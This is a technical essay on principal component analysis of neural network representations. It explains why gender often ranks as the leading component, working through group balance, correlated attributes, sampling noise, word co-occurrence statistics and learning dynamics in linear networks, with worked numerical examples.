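Comparing identity with gender slightly favours identity. Each person in the set has only one gender label, so the division into 3,531 people must explain at least as much variance as the division into two groups. Even without the comparison, 0.45% is a small share. That figure need not contradict the findings of Howard and colleagues, who averaged over many images of each person, looked at gender and race together, and analysed similarity scores. Averaging removes variation between photographs of the same person, which leaves a larger share for anything that distinguishes people.

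### How the choice of set limits each result

The table lists the input to each PCA and what the first component tracked. Several studies don't report the share of variance the first component explained, so it is hard to say how far ahead of the others it was.

| Study | Set given to PCA | First component | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smirnov | "I" tokens, one for each combination of author gender and age | Gender | Not reported |
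| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Differences within 10 gendered word pairs | Gender | More than half |
| An and colleagues | Differences within 9 gendered word pairs, four language models | Gender | 32–42% |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 personality scales, with gender, age and nationality removed | Intellectual competence | 37% |
| Markopoulos and colleagues | Embeddings of 1,196 speakers | Gender, over the first two components | Not reported |
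| *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* | Embeddings of 2,293 speakers | Mainly pitch, over the first few components | Over 75% for the first 16 |
| Janse van Rensburg and colleagues | Speech features averaged over each utterance | Pitch and gender | Not reported |
| Murata and colleagues | Weight changes for 10 speakers | Gender | Not reported |
| Härkönen and colleagues | A million vectors for generated portraits | Apparent gender | 85% for the first 100 |
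| Howard and colleagues | Average similarity scores among 333 people | Gender and race, over the first two components | 12–27% for the first two |
| Parde and colleagues | 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people | Identity | Gender: 0.45% of a typical unit |

Every set in the table consists of people, their voices or faces, or words that describe them, so the claim that gender dominates holds only within such sets. In the two word-pair studies, it holds only for the differences between words chosen for their gender. Smirnov's result concerns a single word divided by author. The results for voices come mostly from vectors that represent a speaker or a whole utterance, so the words spoken were unlikely to determine the leading components. None of these studies found gender on the first component of a general sample of text, sound or images. Even a set made up entirely of people may not have gender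 on its first component, as with the photographs that Parde and colleagues used.

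## How an attribute's size and balance decide its rank

The variance that a two-valued attribute adds to a set of representations depends on how far apart the two groups' average representations are and how evenly the items divide between the groups. The distance results from the network's training, but the balance depends on which items someone chose to include.

### The variance from a single attribute

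Suppose that a proportion p of the items have the attribute, and that the two group averages are a distance Δ apart. The overall mean lies on the line between the averages, nearer to the larger group. It is (1 − p)Δ from the average of the items with the attribute and pΔ from the average of the rest. The difference between the groups therefore contributes this much variance along the mean-difference direction:

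p · (1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p) · p²Δ² = p(1 − p)Δ²

Any variation within the groups along the same direction adds to this amount. In the earlier example with father, son, mother and daughter, the male and female averages were (7, 6) and (3, 2), so Δ² is 32. Half the words are male, so the gender difference contributes 0.25 × 32 = 8, which is the variance of the first component. The same calculation for generation gives 2, the variance of the second component.

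The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two groups are the same size. The averages of unequal groups must be further apart to contribute as much variance, and the last column below shows how much further.

| Items with the attribute | p(1 − p) | Distance needed, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.67 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 5.03 |

This is one reason gender so often ranks high. It divides most samples of people nearly in half, and even a 70–30 split lowers its variance by only 16% from the maximum. Several of the sets in the previous section were balanced by design, such as the five men and five women in Murata and colleagues' experiment.

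Attributes with many values are at a disadvantage because their variance is spread over many directions. If people were divided equally among 28 occupations, and every pair of occupation averages were the same distance Δ apart, occupation would contribute a total variance of 0.48Δ², nearly twice as much as an evenly split gender with the same Δ. But each of occupation's 27 perpendicular directions would have a variance of only 0.018Δ², so gender would still rank higher. Graded attributes such as age are at a disadvantage because many people fall between the extremes. If ages were spread evenly along a line of length Δ, their variance would be a third of what it would be with half the people at each end.

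Balance also affects where the groups appear on a plot. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed that with genetic data from two populations, the larger sample lies closer to zero on the first component. With 80 genomes from one population and 20 from the other, zero is a fifth of the way from the larger group to the smaller one. A tight cluster near zero with a few points far to one side may therefore reflect an ordinary two-valued attribute that few of the items have.

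### Ten kinship words

Generation can have more than two values, so its rank depends on which generations are in the set. Take ten words: grandfather, grandmother, father, mother, brother, sister, son, daughter, grandson and granddaughter. Let g be 1 for the male words and −1 for the female ones, and let h run from 2 for the grandparents to −2 for the grandchildren. Suppose that a network represents each word as

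x = a·g·e₁ + b·h·e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length one, and a and b are the strengths of gender and generation. Every generation has one male and one female word, so the two attributes are uncorrelated and each gets its own component. The average of g² is 1, so gender has variance a². The average of h² is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, so generation has variance 2b².

Let a be 1.2 and b be 1. Each male word is then 2.4 away from its female counterpart, while neighbouring generations are 1 apart. Generation still ranks first, with a variance of 2 against 1.44 for gender, because the grandparents and grandchildren are far from the middle.

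Now drop those four words. The average of h² falls to 2/3, gender stays at 1.44, and gender leads.

| Word list | Variance from gender | Variance from generation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words | 1.44 | 2 | Generation (58%) |
| Without grandparents and grandchildren | 1.44 | 0.67 | Gender (68%) |

As in the four-word example, only the list has changed, not the vectors.

The attributes' ranking can change even if the list of words doesn't. If a researcher collects hidden states from running text, every occurrence of a word counts as an item, and people probably write "mother" more often than "granddaughter". If each of the six middle words occurred three times as often as each of the other four, the variance from generation would be 28/22, or 1.27, and gender would rank first again. Geneticists have had the same problem with real samples. *Principal Component Analyses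 (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* shows that different sample sizes can lead to conflicting interpretations.

### Attributes that vary together

Leaving out only "grandmother" and "grandson" makes gender and generation correlated, because the oldest remaining word is male and the youngest is female. In coordinates along e₁ and e₂, the covariance matrix has rows (1.44, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.5). The first principal component is 46 degrees from the gender direction, so it mixes the two attributes almost equally, and it explains 70% of the variance. Grandfather has the highest score (2.28) and granddaughter the lowest (−2.28), while son and mother are close together in the middle (0.10 and −0.10). Someone who looked only at the extremes might call this axis "authority", although the network in the example represents only gender and generation.

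Correlation has a larger effect when a network represents two attributes along the same direction. If their strengths are a and b, each attribute has variance one before scaling, and their correlation is ρ, the variance along the shared direction is

a² + b² + 2ρab

With both strengths equal to one, this is 2 for uncorrelated attributes, 3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 4 for attributes that always occur together. (If two positively correlated attributes point in opposite directions, the last term is negative and they partly cancel.)

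Many weak attributes with perpendicular directions can also combine into a strong component if they are correlated. Suppose k attributes each have a variance of 1 and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ. The first component then weights them all equally and has variance 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For ten attributes with a correlation of 0.3, the first component has a variance of 3.7 out of a total of 10. It therefore explains 37% of the variance, although each attribute accounts for only 10%. The other nine components explain 7% each. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* describes the same pattern in patches of natural images, where the brightness of each pixel is correlated with the rest and one component with nearly equal weights stands out. The "overall size" component of Jolliffe and Cadima's fossil teeth probably has a similar origin.

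Gender correlates with voice pitch, first name, clothing and hair length, and to some degree with occupation and choice of words. A network that represents several of these could have a leading component that people would call gender, even if gender itself contributed only part of the variance. In the speech network that Janse van Rensburg and colleagues studied, for example, pitch and gender were on the same component.

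### Ties and near-ties

In the ten-word example, gender and generation tie when a² = 2b². If a is 1.414 and b is 1, both have a variance of 2, and so does every other direction in the plane they span. Any two perpendicular directions in that plane are then equally valid as the first two components. One program might return gender and generation, while another might return two diagonals, one running from grandfather to granddaughter and the other from grandmother to grandson. Three equally common groups whose averages are all the same distance apart also produce a tie.

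Exact ties hardly ever occur in real data, but near-ties cause much the same trouble, because a small accident of sampling can turn the components a long way. Suppose that the sample happens to contain a slight association between gender and generation, so that their covariance is ε instead of zero. The first component then turns by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂)

and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two variances. For ε = 0.1 and the original variances of 2 and 1.44, the angle is about 10 degrees. If a were 1.4 instead of 1.2, the variances would be 2 and 1.96, and the same accident would turn the component by 39 degrees.

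Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a general limit on this error. For the first component it is

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Here C is the population covariance matrix, Ĉ is the sample covariance matrix, and ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest change in variance that sampling causes along any direction. In the example, this change is 0.1, which limits the angle to 21 degrees for the larger gap. For the smaller gap, the right-hand side is 5, which puts no limit on the angle because a sine cannot exceed 1. The theorem covers the worst case, so errors are often smaller. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a bound that works with smaller gaps if the errors are unrelated to the structure of the matrix.

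Climate scientists, who use PCA to find patterns in the weather, have a formula for the typical error. According to Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, two components with a variance ratio of r = λ₂/λ₁ mix by a typical angle, in radians, of

√r / ((1 − r)√n)

where n is the number of independent items. For variances of 2 and 1.44, this gives 17 degrees with 100 items and between 5 and 6 degrees with 1,000. For 2 and 1.96, even 100,000 items leave an error of about 9 degrees. The items must also be independent. Quadrelli and colleagues counted their 168 months of weather as only about 150, because each month resembles the one before. Tokens from the same conversation presumably overlap far more, so 10,000 hidden states from 50 conversations may be worth much less than the number suggests.

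An older rule of thumb is that components should not be interpreted separately if the error ranges of their variances overlap, where a variance λ estimated from n items has a sampling error of roughly λ√(2/n). Variances of 2 and 1.44 pass this test with about 76 items, while 2 and 1.96 need nearly 20,000. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, advises treating components with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair, which can still be meaningful. If both are well separated from the third component, the plane they span is stable even though the axes within it are not.

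A clear difference between groups may not line up with either of the first two principal components. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, plotted people from Thailand, China and Japan on the first two components of 40,560 genetic markers. The Japanese group was clearly distinct, but neither component separated it by itself. A researcher who compared nationality with one component at a time could have underestimated how clearly the data reflected it.

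### When noise hides an attribute

With too few items, the leading component may be unrelated to the attribute that truly has the most variance. Statisticians study this with the spiked covariance model, in which every direction has the same noise variance σ² and one direction has extra variance, called the spike. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, analysed a version in which the source of the extra variance need not follow a bell curve, so the analysis covers a two-valued attribute, whose spike is p(1 − p)Δ².

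Let s be the spike divided by the noise variance, and let γ be the number of coordinates divided by the number of items. When both numbers are large, the first component points partly along the true direction only if

s > √γ

Above this threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions is

cos²θ = (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

Below this threshold, the component is nearly perpendicular to the true direction and "gives no information" about it (Johnstone and Paul, 2018, *PCA in High Dimensions*).

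Suppose representations have 4,000 coordinates, each with a noise variance of one, and the group averages are 4 units apart. The spike is 4 if the attribute is evenly split, 1.44 if 10% of the items have it, and 0.16 if 1% do. The table shows the angle between the first component and the attribute's true direction, assuming the set has no other attributes.

| Number of items | Threshold for s | Even split | 10% | 1% |
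|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 52° | Not recovered | Not recovered |
| 4,000 | 1 | 30° | 56° | Not recovered |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 6° | 12° | Not recovered |

The evenly split attribute passes the threshold at 250 items, but the attribute found in only 1% of items needs about 159,000. The gap is this large because the required number of items grows with the square of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of items that have the attribute.

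The group averages for each of these attributes are four standard deviations apart, so anyone who knew the right direction could classify about 98% of the items correctly. Labels make that direction much easier to find. With 1,000 items, of which 100 have the attribute, PCA fails to find it, while the difference between the group means gives a direction about 59 degrees from the true one. An item with the attribute would still score higher along this direction than one without it about 93% of the time. Wu and colleagues had only 144 texts per concept, so noise may have contributed to the low score of the first principal component in their comparison.

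Another method without labels would not necessarily do better. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that when the data are normally distributed and the direction could be anywhere, no method can usefully estimate it below the threshold. Patterson and colleagues found something similar when they simulated two groups of 50 people with 1,600 genetic markers and varied how much the groups differed. Below the predicted threshold, neither PCA nor STRUCTURE, a widely used clustering program, could reliably recover the groups. Success was variable at the threshold and nearly certain above it.

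More coordinates can help if they carry information about the attribute as well as noise. When McVean simulated the samples of 80 and 20 genomes, the first component separated the populations with 1,000 markers but not with 10 or 100. With 10 markers, it showed clusters that had formed by chance and were unrelated to the populations.

PCA returns a first component even for pure noise, and its variance can look large. With 1,000 items and 4,000 coordinates, the largest variance in a sample of pure noise is about 9, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. Adding the evenly split attribute raises this only to about 10. It is therefore sensible to compare the results with random data, as Bolukbasi and colleagues and An and colleagues did. Nadler found that as the attribute weakens or the noise grows, the first component in a finite sample can quite suddenly stop tracking the true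 direction. This happens when the largest variance due to noise exceeds the variance due to the attribute.

Noise in real representations varies by direction, so these numbers are only a guide. Nadler found that, when coordinates greatly outnumber items, unequal noise raises the threshold for a given average noise variance. Averaging several responses for each item makes an attribute easier to detect. If each of the 1,000 items were the mean of 100 independent responses, the noise variance would fall to a hundredth of its value, and s for the attribute that 10% of the items have would rise from 1.44 to 144, far above the threshold of 2. This helps explain how Lu and colleagues found a clear first component with only a few hundred role vectors, each averaged over as many as 1,200 answers. However, averaging reduces only the variation between answers, not the many small differences between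 the roles themselves.

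## How training makes shared distinctions large

A two-valued attribute contributes p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance, where p is the share of examples in one group and Δ is the distance between the two groups' average representations. Training determines that distance, and two bodies of theory help explain why it becomes large for some attributes and stays small for others. One starts from counts of which words occur near each other, and the other from the order in which a layered network learns. In both, a distinction becomes large when many words, contexts or properties share it.

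### Attributes that change which words occur together

Methods such as word2vec learn embeddings by predicting a word's neighbours. They never build a table of counts, but the vectors they learn come close to summarising one. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, build on an earlier proof that a common variant of word2vec fits dot products of its vectors to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of words, minus a constant. PMI is the logarithm of

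M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear together in a short stretch of text, and P(i) is the frequency of word i. M is 1 if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 2 if they do so twice as often.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, devised a model in which M has a simple structure. Each word is a list of d attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not royal and female or male. Every combination of values is a word, which makes 2ᵈ words. Each attribute multiplies M by a factor of its own, regardless of the other attributes. If a share p of the words in running text have the attribute, and q = p/(1 − p), the factors are:

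| | Second word has the attribute | Second word lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| First word has the attribute | 1 + s | 1 − qs |
| First word lacks it | 1 − qs | 1 + q²s |

The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the attribute affects a word's context. The q terms keep the average effect neutral, so each word keeps its overall frequency. With an even split, q is 1, and the factor is 1 + s for words that match and 1 − s for words that differ.

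In an example with four words, s is 0.5 for gender and 0.2 for royalty, and both attributes are evenly split. "Queen" and "woman" match in gender and differ in royalty, so their entry in M is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

| M | queen | king | woman | man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| king | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| woman | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| man | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

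This table is a Kronecker product, meaning that it consists of copies of the gender table, each multiplied by an entry of the royalty table. Its eigenvectors are products of the smaller tables' eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are products of their eigenvalues. The pattern +1 for female words and −1 for male words is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, because multiplying it by M doubles it. The royalty pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.8. A third pattern, which gives queen and man one sign and king and woman the other, has an eigenvalue of 0.4. The fourth is constant across the words, so centring removes it.

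If the dot products of the embeddings reproduce M, each eigenvector of M becomes a coordinate of the embeddings, and the variance of that coordinate is the eigenvector's eigenvalue divided by the number of words. Gender has a variance of 0.5, royalty 0.2 and the third pattern 0.1. Gender is the first component, with 62.5% of the variance, because it has the largest effect on which words occur together.

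The third pattern represents only the combination of the two attributes. With more attributes, such combinations can rank above single attributes. For example, two attributes with s = 0.8 have a combined pattern of strength 0.64, which is larger than a third attribute with s = 0.5. Taking logarithms removes the combined patterns because it turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. For the log of the table above, the eigenvalues are 2.20 for gender, 0.81 for royalty and exactly zero for the combination, so gender explains 73% of the variance.

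### The advantage of an even split

The eigenvalue for an uneven attribute follows from rewriting its table of factors as

(all ones) + s·wwᵀ, with w = (1, −q)

The all-ones part treats every word alike. To first order in s, the eigenvalue for the difference between having and lacking the attribute is s times the squared length of w along the direction (1, −1)/√2, which comes to s(1 + q)²/2. Each of the other d − 1 attributes contributes a factor of about 2, from its own all-ones part. The eigenvalue in the full matrix is therefore approximately

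λ ≈ 2ᵈ⁻² · s(1 + q)²

(The formula in Korchinski and colleagues' text has the exponent −(d − 2), but their eigenvalues for the separate tables, and their own worked example with two attributes, give d − 2.)

Dividing by the 2ᵈ words gives a variance of s(1 + q)²/4. Half the words in this vocabulary have the attribute, so p(1 − p), calculated over the vocabulary, is always 0.25, and the squared distance between the groups is

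Δ² ≈ s(1 + q)²

The imbalance in running text thus affects the distance itself.

| Share of running text with the attribute | Δ² | Relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4s | 1 |
| 30% | 2.04s | 0.51 |
| 10% | 1.23s | 0.31 |
| 1% | 1.02s | 0.26 |

At equal s, the evenly split attribute has 3.24 times the variance of the one found in 10% of the text. Counting every occurrence of a word as a separate item would raise the ratio to 9, because the uneven sample would further reduce the rarer attribute's variance.

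The condition "at equal s" matters a great deal, because words that share a rare topic can be far more closely associated than words that share a gender. Korchinski and colleagues limit s to 1, which means that two words with the attribute occur together at most twice as often as chance. Technical terms from the same field can easily exceed that. For the logarithm of M, the exact strength of an attribute is

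γ = ¼ [log(1 + s) + log(1 + q²s) − 2 log(1 − qs)]

If words sharing an attribute that 10% of words have occurred together five times as often as chance (s = 4), γ would be 0.71, compared with 0.55 for an evenly split attribute with s = 0.5. An even split helps make γ large for gender, but gender must also have a substantial effect on context.

Most words have no gender, which the two-valued model ignores. Korchinski and colleagues also analysed a version in which an attribute can be neutral, and the contrast between its two poles kept almost the same eigenvalue in that attribute's table. But neutral words lie near the middle of the axis and add little variance to it. If only 5% of the words in a set were gendered, the variance along the gender axis would be about a twentieth of the variance for the gendered words alone. This fits the earlier results, in which gender was the leading component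 in sets of people but not in any general sample of text.

### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues compared their model with word counts from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families. For each analogy, they computed a combination such as king − man + woman and checked whether the nearest word vector was the correct answer, in this case "queen". This works when the differences between matched words are parallel, which is the case if each attribute has its own direction.

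Embeddings built from log M did better than those built from M, and they remained accurate as the researchers added dimensions. The model predicts both results. With M, extra dimensions bring in combinations of attributes, which distort the parallelograms. With log M, d dimensions are enough in the evenly split version of the model, because the remaining eigenvalues are zero.

The researchers also reset the counts for the matched pairs to chance level, and accuracy barely fell. For gender, the reset would remove any information about how often "king" appears near "queen" or "man" near "woman". A model with 12 attributes has 4,096 words and about 16.8 million matrix entries, of which only 4,096 pair words that differ in gender alone. Gender also affects all the other entries. "King" and "queen" differ in how often they appear near "he", "she", "beard" and "dress", and these differences are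 enough to place them on the axis.

Random errors in the counts largely cancel for the same reason. If each entry of log M has an independent error of size σ, the errors can shift an eigenvalue by roughly 2σ√(2ᵈ), whereas the attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to 2ᵈ. With 12 attributes, the shift is at most about 128σ, while the attribute's eigenvalue is in the thousands. In a simulation, the structure survived even when the researchers kept only 15% of the 4,096 words and added noise to the remaining entries, which made up less than 3% of the original matrix.

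These tests support the claim that attributes have consistent directions, but they are little help in determining which direction has the most variance, because even a weak attribute can produce perfect analogies if its differences are parallel. The spread of the eigenvalues is more relevant to how the directions rank. Korchinski and colleagues found a broad range of eigenvalues in the Wikipedia data, as one would expect if attributes differ greatly in their effect on context. Some earlier theories had assumed that word vectors point equally in all directions, which would give every direction the same variance.

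### Embeddings keep the largest patterns

The link between eigenvalues and embeddings can be made more exact. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, draw on a proof that word2vec's training approximately solves a matrix problem: find vectors whose dot products come as close as possible to

M*(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

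This quantity is nearly equal to the PMI, but it can never go below −2 or above 2. For "queen" and "king" in the example, M* is −0.50 and the PMI is −0.51. If φ is the eigenvector with the nth-largest eigenvalue λ of M*, in absolute value, then word i's coordinate along the nth component of the embeddings is

φ(i) · √|λ|

An embedding with 100 dimensions therefore keeps the 100 strongest patterns in the word counts across the whole vocabulary and drops the rest. For a smaller set of words, such as kinship terms, the principal components come from the centred block of the matrix that covers those words, if the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce that block. The strongest pattern in the set therefore still depends on which words are chosen.

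Karkada and colleagues used this to study attributes with a continuous range of values. They assumed that how often two words occur together depends only on how far apart they are, for instance on the number of years between 1850 and 1900. The first component then varies slowly, from one end of the range to the other. The second separates the middle from both ends, and later components oscillate faster. If the association between words falls off exponentially with distance, on a scale σ, the component with frequency k has a variance proportional to

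2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

so slow patterns always come first. With σ equal to half the range, the first three components explain 45%, 20% and 9% of the variance.

Embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia followed these curves closely for the years 1700 to 2020, except for kinks around the two world wars. The many articles about the wars make those years unlike the years around them. Months formed a circle, as expected if December is as close to January as June is to July.

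The circle of months also draws on the whole vocabulary. When Karkada and colleagues reset every count of two months occurring together to chance level, the months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", so the other words carry enough information to recover the calendar. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. In the researchers' theory, the eigenvalue grows with the number of words that share the seasonal variable, while pairs of months account for only 144 entries of the matrix.

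### Gender and generation in the same word counts

Generation resembles a continuous attribute more than a two-valued one, because parents are closer to grandparents than children are. Suppose that each step between generations halves the association between kinship words. For the ten words from grandfather to granddaughter, the five generations would then have these scores on the first generational component, scaled so that the largest is 1:

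| Grandparents | Parents | Siblings | Children | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.78 | −1 |

The generations are in order but not evenly spaced. This component holds only 44% of the variance due to generation. Another 26% lies on a component that separates the siblings, and to a lesser extent the parents and children, from the oldest and youngest generations. Age similarly took up two components in Smirnov's "I" tokens, one for younger authors and one for older ones.

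Karkada and colleagues also combined a continuous attribute with two-valued ones. They used season, but the same algebra applies to generation. If gender and generation affect word counts independently, their contributions to the PMI add up and their components are perpendicular. Let the gender term be +0.3 for words of the same gender and −0.3 otherwise. Let the generation term be 1 within a generation, 0.5 one step away, 0.25 two steps away, and so on. (These numbers are invented.)

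| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.30 | 35% |
| Generation, oldest to youngest | 0.25 | 29% |
| Generation, middle against both ends | 0.15 | 17% |
| Generation, two finer patterns | 0.16 in total | 19% |

Generation has nearly twice as much total variance as gender, but gender has the leading component because all its variance lies along one direction. If the gender term were 0.2 instead of 0.3, generation would lead. Nobody seems to have measured these terms for kinship words, so we can't tell from this example which attribute leads in real text.

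Gender affects many kinds of context in English. Pronouns, titles, first names and kinship terms all match the gender of the person they refer to. In the model, it makes no difference whether such an effect comes from meaning or grammar, so the Russian past-tense endings that may have influenced Smirnov's result could also produce a large s.

### The order in which a layered network learns

Word counts explain embeddings, but many networks learn to predict an item's properties instead of its neighbours. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved a simple case exactly. Their network has an input unit for each item, a hidden layer and an output unit for each property. It is linear, meaning each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the output for an input x is W²W¹x. Training adjusts both matrices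 in small steps to reduce the squared error.

One of their examples involves a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In the following variant, each has two properties, one shared with its relative and one of its own:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
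| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

What the network learns, and when, depends on the singular value decomposition of this table, which splits it into modes:

table = Σ s·uvᵀ

Each mode pairs a pattern across the items, v, with a pattern across the properties, u. The singular value s (unrelated to Korchinski and colleagues' s) is the strength of the pairing. One mode separates the animals from the plants, with s = √3 ≈ 1.73. Another separates the canary from the salmon, and another the oak from the rose, both with s = 1. The remaining mode is the average of all four items, which centring removes. The variance of the properties along a mode is proportional to s², so the animal–plant mode accounts for 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 60% of the remaining variance.

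At the start of training, all weights are small and random. Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. Saxe and colleagues showed that, if both layers carry the mode equally and the inputs are uncorrelated with each other,

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first, when a is near zero, because each layer's adjustments are proportional to the strength of the other layer. It accelerates as a increases and stops once a reaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts from a₀:

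a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

If the mode starts at a small strength ε, it comes within ε of its final value after a time of about

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

Stronger modes are therefore learned sooner. With ε = 0.001, the animal–plant distinction takes 4.3τ to learn and the finer ones take 6.9τ. A network with a single layer of weights learns every mode on nearly the same timescale, so the ordering depends on having a hidden layer.

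The hidden representations follow from the same solution. Item i's coordinate along a mode is

h(i) = √a · v(i)

and it ends at √s · v(i). The two layers of weights share the mode's strength equally, which is where the square root comes from. The variance in the hidden layer is therefore proportional to s rather than s². After training, the animal–plant axis holds 1.73/(1.73 + 1 + 1) = 46% of the hidden variance, compared with 60% of the variance in the properties. Midway through training, its share is much higher:

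| Time | a, animal–plant | a, each finer distinction | Animal–plant share of hidden variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 33% |
| τ | 0.03 | 0.007 | 68% |
| 2τ | 0.64 | 0.05 | 86% |
| 3τ | 1.64 | 0.29 | 74% |
| 4τ | 1.73 | 0.75 | 54% |
| End of training | 1.73 | 1 | 46% |

If training stopped early, the broad distinction would look even more dominant. A narrow hidden layer has a similar effect. The best linear network with only two hidden units would keep the average and the animal–plant mode, so it would represent the canary and the salmon identically.

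The theory fixes these axes only up to a rotation of the hidden layer, so a given hidden unit might respond to canaries and oaks in one trained network and to something else in another. The rotation leaves distances between items unchanged, so PCA finds the same components in both networks. This holds only if the initial weights are small. Two networks that start from large random weights can compute the same outputs with quite different distances between items, and then the strongest mode in the data may not have the most variance in the hidden layer.

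### Why broad distinctions usually lead

The four-item example is built to favour the broad split, but the result holds for a whole class of tree-shaped data. Saxe and colleagues imagined each property evolving down a tree. It starts at the root as present or absent, with equal probability, and has a small chance of switching on every branch. Items that separated recently therefore share more properties. If every category on a level has the same number of subcategories, the squared singular value for a category, up to a constant, is

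λ = (an item's total similarity to members of its own category, itself included) − (its total similarity to members of a sibling category)

Suppose eight items sit on a tree that splits in two three times, with a 15% chance of switching on each branch. Two items have a similarity of 0.49 if they are from the same final pair, 0.24 if they are from neighbouring pairs, and 0.12 if they are from opposite halves of the tree. For the broadest split, λ is (1 + 0.49 + 2 × 0.24) − 4 × 0.12, which comes to 1.50 when calculated with the unrounded similarities.

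| Distinction | Number of such distinctions | λ | Share of property variance, each | Share of hidden variance, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the halves | 1 | 1.50 | 27% | 20% |
| Between pairs within a half | 2 | 1.01 | 18% | 16% |
| Between items within a pair | 4 | 0.51 | 9% | 12% |

The broad split has the largest λ because it adds up similarities over more items. Saxe and colleagues proved that λ always falls from broader to finer levels in data generated this way. The lead can be small, though, and in this example the broad split accounts for only one-fifth of the hidden variance.

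A finer distinction can have a larger λ than a broader one if sibling categories are strongly dissimilar. Suppose there are eight items: two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Let the similarity be 1 for an item with itself, 0.5 within each pair, and 0 between animals and plants. If the similarity is 0.3 between birds and fish and between trees and flowers, then λ is 2.1 for animals against plants and 0.9 for birds against fish. If it is −0.3 instead, because birds tend to have exactly the properties that fish lack, the two values swap. The leading components would then separate birds from fish and trees from flowers, and a linear network would learn these distinctions first. Saxe and colleagues suggest this may be why people often find middle-level categories such as "bird" easier to name than "animal" or "robin".

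### Distinctions shared across categories

Gender doesn't fit neatly into a tree, since there are men and women in every family, country and profession. Saxe and colleagues call this a cross-cutting structure and give male and female as an example. If the canary and the rose in the first example are also brightly coloured, the network gains a bright–dull distinction of this kind, with a squared singular value of 2. Although this distinction depends on a single property, it comes second, ahead of the difference that remains within each pair, because items in both branches share that property.

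Suppose there are eight people, half English and half Italian, with two families from each country and one man and one woman per family. Each person has a language, a surname and a pronoun. Nationality then has a squared singular value of 6, because people with the same surname also share a language. Gender has a value of 4, and the difference between the two families in each country has a value of 2. If each person also has a title, such as "Mr" or "Ms" (for simplicity, the same in both languages), the value for gender rises to 8 and becomes the largest.

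If the men and women differed just as much but in a different way in each family, so that every person had one trait of their own instead of a shared pronoun, the total variance due to these differences would be the same. But it would be spread over four directions, each with a squared singular value of 1, whereas the shared difference puts it all in a single component with a squared singular value of 4.

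Distinctions with too little support may not be learned at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of Kₒ items that share K_f properties, hidden among Nₒ items and N_f properties that are otherwise random. A linear network can recover it only if

C = SNR · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

where the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, depends on how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. The number of items and the number of properties count equally. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has C = 1.26. Saxe and colleagues describe such a category as easily learned, but it is only just above the threshold. According to their own formula, the learned pattern of properties would have a correlation of about 0.43 with the true one.

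Generation has some of the same advantages, because every family has parents and children, and school, work and retirement tend to come at the same stages of life. Saxe and colleagues found that when items form a chain in which neighbours share the most properties, the first dimension encodes position roughly linearly. This supports the idea of a generational axis if a network represents generation the same way in every family. Paccanaro and Hinton's model did not, since it ordered the English and Italian generations in opposite directions.

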